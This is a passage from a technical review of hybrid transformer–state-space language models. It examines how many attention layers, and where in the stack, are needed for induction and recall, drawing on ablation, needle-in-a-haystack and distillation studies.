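Merrill and colleagues prove that hybrids can solve problems related to running computer code that neither transformers nor recurrent models with the same kinds of layer can solve. These problems involve tracking a changing state, which induction does not require, so the result does not affect how many attention layers induction needs.

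### Trained two-layer hybrids

Cooper and colleagues also trained two-layer models on selective copying, with 26 words, numbers from 5 to 10 and sequences of 100 tokens. They trained each design 11 times. Hybrids whose first layer was Mamba reached perfect accuracy with about 2,000 parameters, whereas pure models with six times as many reached only about 90%. Hybrids whose first layer was attention did no better than the pure models. This is expected from the argument about order, since the attention layer cannot use a number that the recurrent layer has not yet passed on.

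Their test of multi-key recall is nearly a test of induction. The model has to find the most recent earlier occurrence of the sequence's final two tokens and return the token that followed. The vocabulary had only eight symbols, so that most pairs would recur within 100 tokens. Pure state-space models did poorly. Hybrids reached 60% accuracy with about one-sixth as many parameters as pure transformers needed.

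The transformers probably had too little capacity for the association step because, with one head per layer, their first layer has to write both preceding tokens into each position in a form that preserves their order. A Mamba layer's convolution makes both tokens available from the start. The experiment did not examine the models' attention patterns, which would show whether the hybrids work this way.

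### One attention layer in five

In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with models of 150 to 160 million parameters. In their first task, the model reads up to 100 random tokens from a vocabulary of 30, then a two-token query that occurred once among them. It must reproduce the three tokens that followed that occurrence.

They compared a 12-layer transformer and 24-layer Mamba and Mamba-2 models with hybrids that place a transformer block after every one, two, three or four Mamba blocks. These hybrids have eight attention layers out of 16, six of 18, five of 20 and four of 20, respectively.

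The best hybrids reached 95% accuracy with the fewest training examples, about a tenth as many as the pure state-space models needed. Transformers with rotary encoding were in between. Transformers without positional encoding were as slow as the state-space models, possibly because finding the previous token was the hard part for them. Even the hybrid with one attention layer in five did far better than pure Mamba, and all the hybrids with a higher proportion of attention layers learned faster than the transformer.

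The hybrids had the smallest recurrent states in the study, with a state dimension of 16. Increasing the state dimension of the pure models to 64 helped them, but not enough to match the transformer, so attention provided a benefit that a fourfold increase in state dimension did not.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues describe the sparsest hybrid as showing the effect of "a single Transformer block", but this block repeats throughout the stack, giving the model four attention layers. The experiment therefore does not test whether one attention layer would be enough.

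The best share of attention layers also depended on what they measured. They trained models on sequences of up to 100 tokens and tested them on up to 1,000. All the hybrids extrapolated better than transformers with rotary encoding, and hybrids with fewer attention layers did better than those with more. The rotary heads may adapt poorly to distances not seen in training, in which case extra attention layers would add more possible sources of error.

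In a second task, the model read 200 shuffled tokens and then had to state the position of one of them. Transformers with rotary encoding learned this after about 7 million examples and hybrids after about 12 million, while pure state-space models did not learn it within 20 million. Increasing the share of attention layers narrowed the gap between hybrids and transformers. The task requires converting a match into a position, which rotary encoding makes easier, so it is weaker evidence about induction than the first task.

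Pantazopoulos and colleagues also tested queries that occur several times with different continuations. Interleaved hybrids chose each continuation about equally often, as transformers did. When the query came before the text instead of after it, Mamba-2 chose a continuation from the last part of the text more than 80% of the time. The hybrids' even spread of choices suggests that attention does the retrieval, but testing this directly would require removing the attention layers or inspecting their patterns.

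### Sweeping the share of attention

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, varied the share more widely. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer. For each kind, they tried 24, 12, 6 and 3 recurrent layers per full attention layer, as well as no attention.

The share of attention layers had little effect on general language tasks. At 340 million parameters, the best version of each design averaged between 43.6% and 45.6% on six standard benchmarks, compared with 44.4% for a transformer. The best Gated DeltaNet version had no attention layers.

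Recall improved substantially as the share of attention layers rose. The researchers recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer to match a transformer's recall, which would mean about three to six attention layers in a 24-layer model. They also found that the recurrent layers that performed best on their own did not always make the best hybrids. If attention supplies the long-term memory, the recurrent layers may need a different strength, such as marking tokens clearly.

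Loss is a poor guide to the number of attention layers that recall requires, because it can be almost the same in a model that has none. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) compares ratios from one Mamba block per attention block to twelve, in models of 350 million and 1 billion parameters. Equal numbers of the two gave the best overall quality, and the paper recommends five Mamba blocks per attention block as the best balance between quality and efficiency. But at 1 billion parameters, a pure Mamba model had a loss of 2.758 on web text, against 2.750 for a pure transformer. Few-shot accuracy is a poor guide for the same reason, since the Mamba model scored 52.3% and the transformer 52.0%.

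A hybrid adapted from Llama 3 8B recalled best with only four full attention layers, according to *Native Hybrid Attention for Efficient Sequence Modeling* (2025), but its other layers also use a form of attention.

The small-model results therefore favor a few attention layers spread through the stack, while the theory requires only one for a single induction step. The two are compatible because a language model has to retrieve many kinds of information, some of which depend on earlier retrievals, and an attention layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Training may also find an induction circuit more easily when one could form in several places.

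### Sequential and parallel layouts

The designer of a deeper hybrid can also place the two kinds of layer side by side. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling*, trained 17 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The hybrids had equal numbers of Mamba and attention layers, and the attention layers had a sliding window of 2,000 tokens.

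They measured recall on eight question-answering and information-extraction tests. Inputs averaged about 1,000 tokens in four of the tests and about 2,500 in the other four. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of models with 430 million parameters, calculated from the scores on the individual tests.

| Layout | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba only | 19.5 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
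| Windowed attention only | 21.0 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Attention, then Mamba | 22.6 | 15.1 | 18.8 |
| Mamba, then attention | 22.3 | 16.4 | 19.3 |
| Parallel, merged by attention | 22.0 | 17.3 | 19.7 |

All the hybrids beat both pure models, and most of their advantage came on the longer inputs. The paper reports an overall average of 12.6% for windowed attention, but the eight scores it lists average 16.3%, so the hybrids' lead over that model is smaller than the reported average suggests.

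Placing Mamba before attention was only half a point better overall, and attention first was slightly ahead on the shorter inputs. But in Cooper and colleagues' two-layer models, the order decided the outcome. One would expect order to matter less in a deep alternating stack, because nearly every attention layer has a Mamba layer below it either way.

The best parallel layout gives both layers the same input and combines their outputs with another attention layer, which uses Mamba's output for its keys and values. Because these keys can contain information from Mamba about preceding tokens, this layout also allows a recurrent layer to do the association step and attention to do the retrieval step. A layout that simply averages the two outputs lacks this connection and scored 18.8%. At 1.3 billion parameters, the layout with the extra attention layer was again slightly ahead of the sequential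 one, at 29.0% against 28.4%.

There is less evidence about where in the stack the attention layers should go. Lee and colleagues removed one block at a time and found that removing the first often cut recall by around 90%. This doesn't show that retrieval happens in the first block, since every later block depends on its output. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also trained a hybrid in which Mamba and attention run in parallel, with a learned gate that controls how much attention contributes at each layer. The gates opened in all layers midway through training but stayed open only in the deeper ones. This fits an arrangement in which recurrent layers prepare the input and attention does the retrieval in deeper layers, although the researchers expect the pattern to vary with the initialisation and training settings.

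### Recall beyond a sliding window

A sliding window saves memory but limits how far back attention can reach. Suppose the sequence contains A B, then 5,000 other tokens, then A again. An attention layer with a window of 2,000 tokens cannot attend to B from the second A, even if the recurrent layer has marked B perfectly. For this pair, the recurrent layer has to store the link from A to B, as it would in a model without attention.

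Stacking windowed layers extends their reach, because a position inside the window may have copied information from further back. But that position, like a recurrent state, has to store the information before A appears again.

If every attention layer in a hybrid has a fixed window, the model's memory consists of its recurrent states and the keys and values in its windows. This memory can be large, but its size is fixed however long the text is, so the bound that Jelassi and colleagues proved for fixed-size states applies to it. Recall at any distance and for any number of pairs therefore requires at least one layer with access to the whole context.

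Cooper and colleagues' constructions do not contradict this, because in both tasks the token to retrieve lies inside the window. In selective copying, it is never more than N tokens back. In their recall task, the words are random and equally common, so every word has probably occurred recently. With a vocabulary of W words, a window of about W·ln(100W) tokens contains all of them with 99% probability. That is about 11,500 tokens for 1,000 words and about 770,000 for 50,000. Many words in real text are rare, so the window would have to be even longer or the model would miss some of them. In these constructions, the recurrent layer carries the small control variable across long distances, not the pairs.

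Lee and colleagues' hybrids recalled information better than the pure models on inputs somewhat longer than their window. On FDA, one of the longer information-extraction tests, the sequential hybrid scored 46.2% at 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 10.3% for windowed attention alone and 4.1% for Mamba alone. But an average input of 2,500 tokens is only slightly longer than the window, so attention could probably reach many of the answers. All the hybrids used the same window and none used full attention, so we can't tell from the study how much the window reduced recall.

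Widening the window in a tiny model does not settle the question either. When Cooper and colleagues did so on selective copying, transformers got worse, and with large windows the hybrids often did no better than the transformers. The researchers attribute this to training difficulties, since a wider window cannot reduce what a model can represent. A cleaner test would be to train larger hybrids that differ only in window size, then vary the distance between the pairs and the query.

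## Attention layers and recall in trained hybrid language models

Several hybrids with billions of parameters are publicly available, so researchers can switch off parts of a trained model and see which abilities it loses. These experiments trace recall to a fairly small number of attention heads. It is harder to tell whether those heads are induction heads, because the experiments measure whether a model finds information in its context, not where its heads attend.

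### Where released hybrids put their attention layers

*Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025) tested five hybrid models between them. The table gives each model's layout.

| Model | Attention layers | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 8 of 26 (31%) | After every two recurrent layers |
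| RecurrentGemma-9B | 12 of 38 (32%) | After every two recurrent layers |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | Fourth layer in each block of eight |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 6 of 43 (14%) | After every six Mamba-2 layers |
| Hymba-1.5B | 32 of 32 | In every layer, in parallel with Mamba |

Memory is a major reason for using few attention layers, since their stored keys and values grow with the context. Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Jamba* that the original Jamba model needs 4 GB for its keys and values at a context of 256,000 tokens. Mixtral, a transformer with a similar number of active parameters, needs 32 GB.

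To choose the share of attention, they trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. Models with attention in one of every four layers and one of every eight both had a summary score of 37.2 on standard benchmarks, slightly ahead of a pure transformer (36.4) and pure Mamba (36.1). They chose one in eight because it needed less compute to run.

As in the sweeps described earlier, pure Mamba and the transformer differed little on standard benchmarks and in their loss on web text. They differed much more when classifying film reviews as positive or negative from worked examples in the prompt. The transformer scored 84.1, Mamba 48.8 and the hybrid 90.9. Mamba often answered with phrases such as "Very Good" or "Funny", although the examples used only "Positive" and "Negative". Lieber and colleagues conjecture that without attention, Mamba has difficulty learning from examples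 in its context.

There is less evidence about the placement of attention layers. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) compares different orders of Mamba, attention and MLP layers by validation loss and finds none significantly better than spreading the attention and MLP layers evenly. Except in Hymba, every attention layer in the table has recurrent layers below it. This order lets attention do the retrieval step.

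Like Olmo Hybrid, Jamba works without a positional encoding, and Lieber and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Adding rotary encoding to a 1.3-billion-parameter version raised its summary benchmark score only from 39.6 to 40.1.

### Removing attention from three hybrids

Michalak and Abreu tested how far retrieval depends on attention in the two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6. They used a needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text. The needle recommended a sandwich in a San Francisco park, the surrounding text was a collection of essays, and the model had to repeat the needle when asked about the best thing to do in the city. The 100 prompts covered ten lengths of up to 4,096 tokens and ten needle positions. The researchers graded each answer from 0 to 5 by the phrases it contained and reported the average as a percentage of the maximum.

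They then removed attention heads in order of how widely each one spread its attention. They measured this by the entropy of the head's weights,

H = −Σ a_t log₂ a_t

where a_t is the weight on token t. A head that attends to a single token has an entropy of 0, while one that attends equally to 1,024 tokens has an entropy of 10. The researchers kept the k heads with the lowest entropy in each layer and set the output of the others to zero.

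With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0%. Repeating the text and the question in the prompt did not help. Repetition can help recurrent models because they have already processed the question when they read the text again, so they can pick out the relevant information.

With a few heads left, the models differed:

- **RecurrentGemma-2B** kept its accuracy until only one of its ten heads per layer remained, provided the researchers removed the heads only while the model was writing its answer. When they also removed heads while it read the prompt, accuracy fell to 20% almost at once.
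- **RecurrentGemma-9B** got gradually worse as the number of heads fell from 16 to 3, and failed at 2.
- **Jamba** scored 100% with 27 or more of its 32 heads per layer, then declined until its accuracy dropped sharply to zero.

Michalak and Abreu conclude from these results that 15% of heads are enough for near-perfect retrieval. That is about 5 of Jamba's 32 heads, but they are inconsistent about where Jamba fails. They say in one place that its accuracy dropped to zero at 6 heads, in another that the tipping point was 4, and in a third that 5 heads preserved near-perfect retrieval. The conclusion also doesn't fit RecurrentGemma-2B, which scored only 50.3% in a later experiment even with all its heads. The evidence that retrieval fails completely without attention is much stronger than the evidence for the 15% threshold.

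### What the hybrids keep without most of their attention

The researchers also ran two broader benchmarks, but only on Jamba. Removing all attention lowered the score by 6.6 points on GLUE, which tests basic language understanding, and by about 42 points on MMLU. Keeping 5 heads per layer limited the MMLU loss to 6 points, but on GLUE it did worse than removing all attention. The researchers take the GLUE result as a sign that entropy is a poor way to choose heads.

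According to the paper's abstract, the reduced model preserved 84% of MMLU performance. This figure may describe how much of attention's contribution survived, since the reduced model avoided about 36 of the 42 points lost without attention. It can't mean 84% of the original score, because the reduced model's six-point loss would then imply an original score of 37.5, which is too low to lose 42 points.

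Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval depends only on attention and that the recurrent layers contribute nothing to it. Their results fit the first claim but don't establish the second, because removing attention would also reduce retrieval to zero if the recurrent layers marked tokens and attention looked them up.

### The conditions for retrieval

In a further experiment on RecurrentGemma-2B, Michalak and Abreu kept all the heads but blocked their attention to certain tokens. They could apply one block while the model read the prompt and another while it wrote the answer. The table shows accuracy on the needle test.

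| Attention allowed while reading | Writing: all tokens | Writing: needle only | Writing: all except the needle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 50.3% | 85.7% | 3.7% |
| All except the needle | 63.0% | 53.0% | 0.0% |
| Needle only | 70.6% | 18.2% | 0.1% |
| None | 68.8% | 17.0% | 0.0% |

In these experiments, retrieval required the model to be able to attend to the needle while writing, and to enough of the surrounding text while either reading or writing. When attention covered only the needle in both phases, accuracy was just 18.2%.

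The exact weights also seem to matter. When the researchers gave every needle token the same weight during writing, accuracy fell to between 0% and 3.7%. These results match those for hiding the needle in every combination they tried, which is surprising because the two changes are so different. The researchers describe the method as probably inadequate.

In the last row of the table, the model used no attention while reading the prompt, yet it retrieved the needle better than the unmodified model did. No attention head could have recorded, at each prompt token, which token came before it, but attention still found the right words while the model was writing. To continue the sentence, a head has to tell which word comes next, so the recurrent layers probably supplied the previous-token information that induction needs.

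RecurrentGemma's attention has a window of 2,048 tokens, so some needles in the longer prompts were outside this window by the time the model generated its answer. Michalak and Abreu found that the model needed access to these needles while it processed the prompt. Tokens still inside the window may have picked up the needle's content earlier, as the stacked windows described in the previous section allow.

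### Gather and aggregate heads

MMLU depends so heavily on attention because of its multiple-choice format. The model has to answer with a letter, so after working out which option is right, it must find that option's letter in the prompt. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, traced this ability to pairs of heads that work in sequence.

One experiment removed layers one at a time from the end of Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer with 32 layers. Accuracy on tests of factual knowledge fell steadily, but MMLU accuracy held up until layer 17 (counting from zero) was removed. The experiment then used the version that ends at layer 17 and kept only one head in each of its last two layers. The table shows the effect of removing these two remaining heads.

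| Heads kept in layers 16 and 17 | MMLU | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| One in each layer | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Only the one in layer 17 | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Only the one in layer 16 | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Chance accuracy on MMLU is 25%, so this reduced model's accuracy depends entirely on both heads. The complete model is less fragile. Removing ten of its most important retrieval heads lowered MMLU accuracy only from 68.1% to 61.9%, though removing twenty lowered it to 38.1%.

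The two heads have different roles:

1. **The gather head** collects the content of a segment of text at the segment's last token. In a list of options, the line break after "B. Access Point" attends to all the tokens of that option and stores a summary of them.
2. **The aggregate head**, in a later layer, attends from the end of the prompt to these summaries. It gives the most weight to the relevant one and copies what it needs from there.

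Bick and colleagues tested this account by restricting where the heads could attend. Gather heads could attend only within each option, and aggregate heads only to the last tokens of the options. The restriction did not change MMLU accuracy in Llama or in two recurrent models, one built on Mamba and one on Mamba-2. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps alone because it shows that these two patterns are sufficient for that accuracy.

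The same heads also work outside multiple-choice questions. In another test, the model had to give the value of one key from a dictionary with entries such as `scallops:84`. With 20 entries, the complete Llama model answered 85.6% correctly. Removing the gather head lowered accuracy to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%.

### How these heads differ from induction heads

Like the induction circuit, this mechanism puts information where a later head can look it up. The table compares the two mechanisms, using the dictionary entry as the example for gather and aggregate heads.

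| Step | Induction circuit | Gather and aggregate heads |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head attends | From each token to the one before it | From the last token of an entry to the whole entry |
| What it writes | The identity of the previous token | A summary containing "scallops" and "84" |
| What the later head matches | The current token against the marks | The question against the summaries |
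| Where the later head attends | To the token it should copy | To the line break that ends the entry |
| What it copies | The identity of the token there | The "84" that the gather head stored there |

An induction head uses the earlier head's output only in its keys (K-composition). An aggregate head must also use it in its values (V-composition), because a line break by itself contains no information about 84.

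The query is different too. The dictionary prompt ends with a phrase like "The value of the key 'scallops' is", so an induction head that used only the current token in its query would search for earlier copies of "is". The model has to carry "scallops" to the end of the prompt before the later head can look it up.

The two kinds of head can therefore score differently on standard tests. On the dictionary, an aggregate head attends to the line break, which is one token after the position that the prefix-matching score measures. It also fails a copying test that checks whether the head raises the logit of the attended token, because it has to predict "84" and not a line break. The same head might still behave as an induction head on repeated random tokens, which have no entries to summarise.

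Mamba's circuit resembles both. Mamba tends to combine a key and its value at the token after the value. In this layout, that token would be the line break if "84" is a single token. Bick and colleagues argue that transformers and state-space models share the gather-and-aggregate mechanism, and attribute Arora and colleagues' different conclusion to the use of shallow models on synthetic tasks. The limits of Arora and colleagues' first test, described earlier, may also explain part of the disagreement.

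### Aggregation in hybrids

Recurrent models carry out this mechanism less well. Their implied attention spreads to neighbouring tokens, and they use more heads for the same task. In reduced models, Llama kept 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head, while Mamba-2 needed two to keep 95% and Mamba needed four to keep 86%.

Hybrid models do much of their recall in their attention layers. Bick and colleagues tested this in Zamba2-7B, which has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers, by blocking attention from the last position in nine heads across two layers. The heads could still move information between earlier positions. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed at 70%. The intact recurrent layers could not make up for the blocked attention.

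Adding attention layers to a model without them gives similar evidence. Researchers trained Mamba-2 layers to imitate Llama's layers one by one, then assembled them into a complete model. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests but only 33% on MMLU, while Llama scored 69% and 67%. The researchers then put back one original attention layer at a time. Most of these changes did little or made the model worse, but restoring layer 17 raised MMLU accuracy to 50%. Restoring a single head in that layer raised it to 44%.

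They recommend placing attention near the middle of a hybrid, where the strongest of these heads appear in both transformers and recurrent models. Validation loss does not support this recommendation, since it showed no clear advantage over even spacing. But it may be too coarse to detect one, because few tokens in ordinary text depend on retrieval from far back.

### Keeping ten heads out of 512

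In later work, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, used the same finding to build hybrids with very little attention. Their method converts a trained transformer (the teacher) into a hybrid in three steps:

1. They remove each attention head of the teacher in turn and measure how far its accuracy falls on the dictionary task.
2. They keep the heads whose removal does the most damage and replace all the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.
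3. They train the hybrid to reproduce the teacher's internal activations and then its predictions, using 12 billion tokens in total.

The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 512 attention heads in 16 layers. SWDE tests how well a model extracts facts from web pages. Coverage is the hybrid's average score on five retrieval-heavy tests as a percentage of the teacher's.

| Attention heads kept | Dictionary task | SWDE | Coverage |
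|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 71.1% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 99.3% | 72.5% | 95.8% |
| Teacher (512) | 99.3% | 78.6% | 100% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, were enough for 95% coverage, and further heads added little. A hybrid made from Qwen2.5 1.5B reached 96.4% with ten of its 336 heads. Even the hybrid with no attention matched the teacher on tests of knowledge.

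The coverage figure is somewhat inflated because one of the five tests is the dictionary task used to choose the heads. Without that task, the ten-head Llama hybrid reaches about 93% of the teacher's average.

Bick and colleagues say that hybrids that keep whole attention layers at regular intervals need at least 25% of the heads to perform similarly to their own hybrids. Most of their results support this, but one layout with attention in three of 16 layers (about 18% of the heads) reached 95.5%. Those were layers 4, 9 and 14, and layers 4 and 9 contain the two heads that mattered most for the teacher's recall. A layout with attention in layers 1, 6 and 11 reached only 82.1%. The choice of layers therefore matters at least as much as their number.

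The teacher's ten most important heads lie in seven different layers, from the first to the eleventh, so they are not equivalent to one attention layer. The result shows that a hybrid needs few heads, but not whether those heads could all be in one or two layers. The hybrid also inherits these heads from a transformer that had already learned to retrieve, so the result doesn't show how many would form in a hybrid trained from scratch.

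### How much the recurrent layers still contribute

If attention handles recall, the recurrent layers should need less memory. Bick and colleagues tested this on the Llama hybrid with 20 attention heads by shrinking the state of its recurrent layers. Reducing the state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered coverage from 95.8% to 90.0% and accuracy on the dictionary task from 99.3% to 90.0%. At a state dimension of 4, coverage was 81.0%, still far above the 49.2% of the hybrid with no attention and the full state.

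They estimate that a hybrid with ten heads and a state dimension of 8 would use 11 MB of memory for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, compared with 36 MB for one that keeps a quarter of its attention layers. But they tested a state dimension of 8 only with 20 heads, so the accuracy of the ten-head version is unknown.

The recurrent heads also take some part in recall. When the researchers removed heads one at a time from the 20-head hybrid, accuracy on the dictionary task fell below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Removing a single recurrent head in layer 9 reduced accuracy to 1.6%. Such a head could be marking or summarising tokens for the attention heads, though the test doesn't identify its role. The result is evidence against a strict division in which recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, although a hybrid made by distillation may be organised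 differently from one trained from scratch.

### From recall to induction

A recall score alone doesn't establish whether a model has induction heads. In the needle test, for example, the needle begins "The best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich". Once the model has written "San Francisco is", an induction head can supply the next word, because the same phrase occurs earlier in the prompt. But the model must first use the question to find this sentence, which a simple induction head cannot do, and it could fail at either step.

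Michalak and Abreu noticed one pattern that resembles induction. At the start of the answer, attention to the needle had a large peak on the exact token the model had to produce next. They suggest that the peak moves along the sentence as the model writes, as an induction head's attention would, but they did not check this. Their method of choosing heads by low entropy also doesn't identify induction heads, since a previous-token head attends almost entirely to one token and would have very low entropy too.

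Lieber and colleagues offer the most direct evidence of induction in a hybrid. They examined a model with 1.3 billion parameters and 24 layers, three of them attention layers, on the film-review task, where each example ends with "Sentiment:" and a label. One head attended strongly from the final colon to the labels of the earlier examples. They found 12 such heads across all three attention layers and call this anecdotal evidence of an emergent induction mechanism.

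These heads may well be induction heads, since the labels directly follow earlier colons. But each review also begins with "Passage:", so a head that matched only the colon would attend to the first word of each review too. The heads may match more than one preceding token, or they may attend to words that express a sentiment. A test on repeated random tokens would distinguish these explanations.

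Researchers can also confuse different kinds of head in transformers. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) identifies induction heads by their prefix-matching scores alone, but acknowledges that a full test should also show copying. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) scores heads separately for abstract induction and for token retrieval, using patterns such as ABA and ABB. The two scores were largely unrelated, which suggests different heads do the two jobs. A head that matters for recall may therefore not have a high induction score.

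Wang and colleagues studied another kind of head in hybrids, function-vector heads. In Hymba and Zamba2-1.2B, these were mainly in the attention layers. When the researchers added the heads' typical output to prompts without examples, accuracy improved clearly if they added it in the attention heads but only marginally if they added it in the Mamba heads. This shows that attention also matters for learning from examples, but the researchers left induction heads for future work.

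### Induction scores and formation during training

None of these studies reports prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens for the heads of a hybrid. These scores would be simple to measure, because a hybrid's attention layers have ordinary attention weights and the standard test fits easily inside RecurrentGemma's window. The test would need a copying score or an ablation alongside it, because the prefix-matching score would miss any attention heads that follow Mamba's one-token delay.

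The studies also examine finished models, so they don't show when such heads form. The closest evidence comes from Pantazopoulos and colleagues, who found that the attention gates in a small parallel hybrid opened midway through training, but open gates don't show what the heads are doing. Tracking formation would require snapshots from throughout a hybrid's training, like those Pythia provides for transformers, and a transformer trained on the same data for comparison. If recurrent layers supply the association step early in training, the hybrid's induction heads should form sooner than the transformer's, as induction heads did in the two-layer model with smeared keys.
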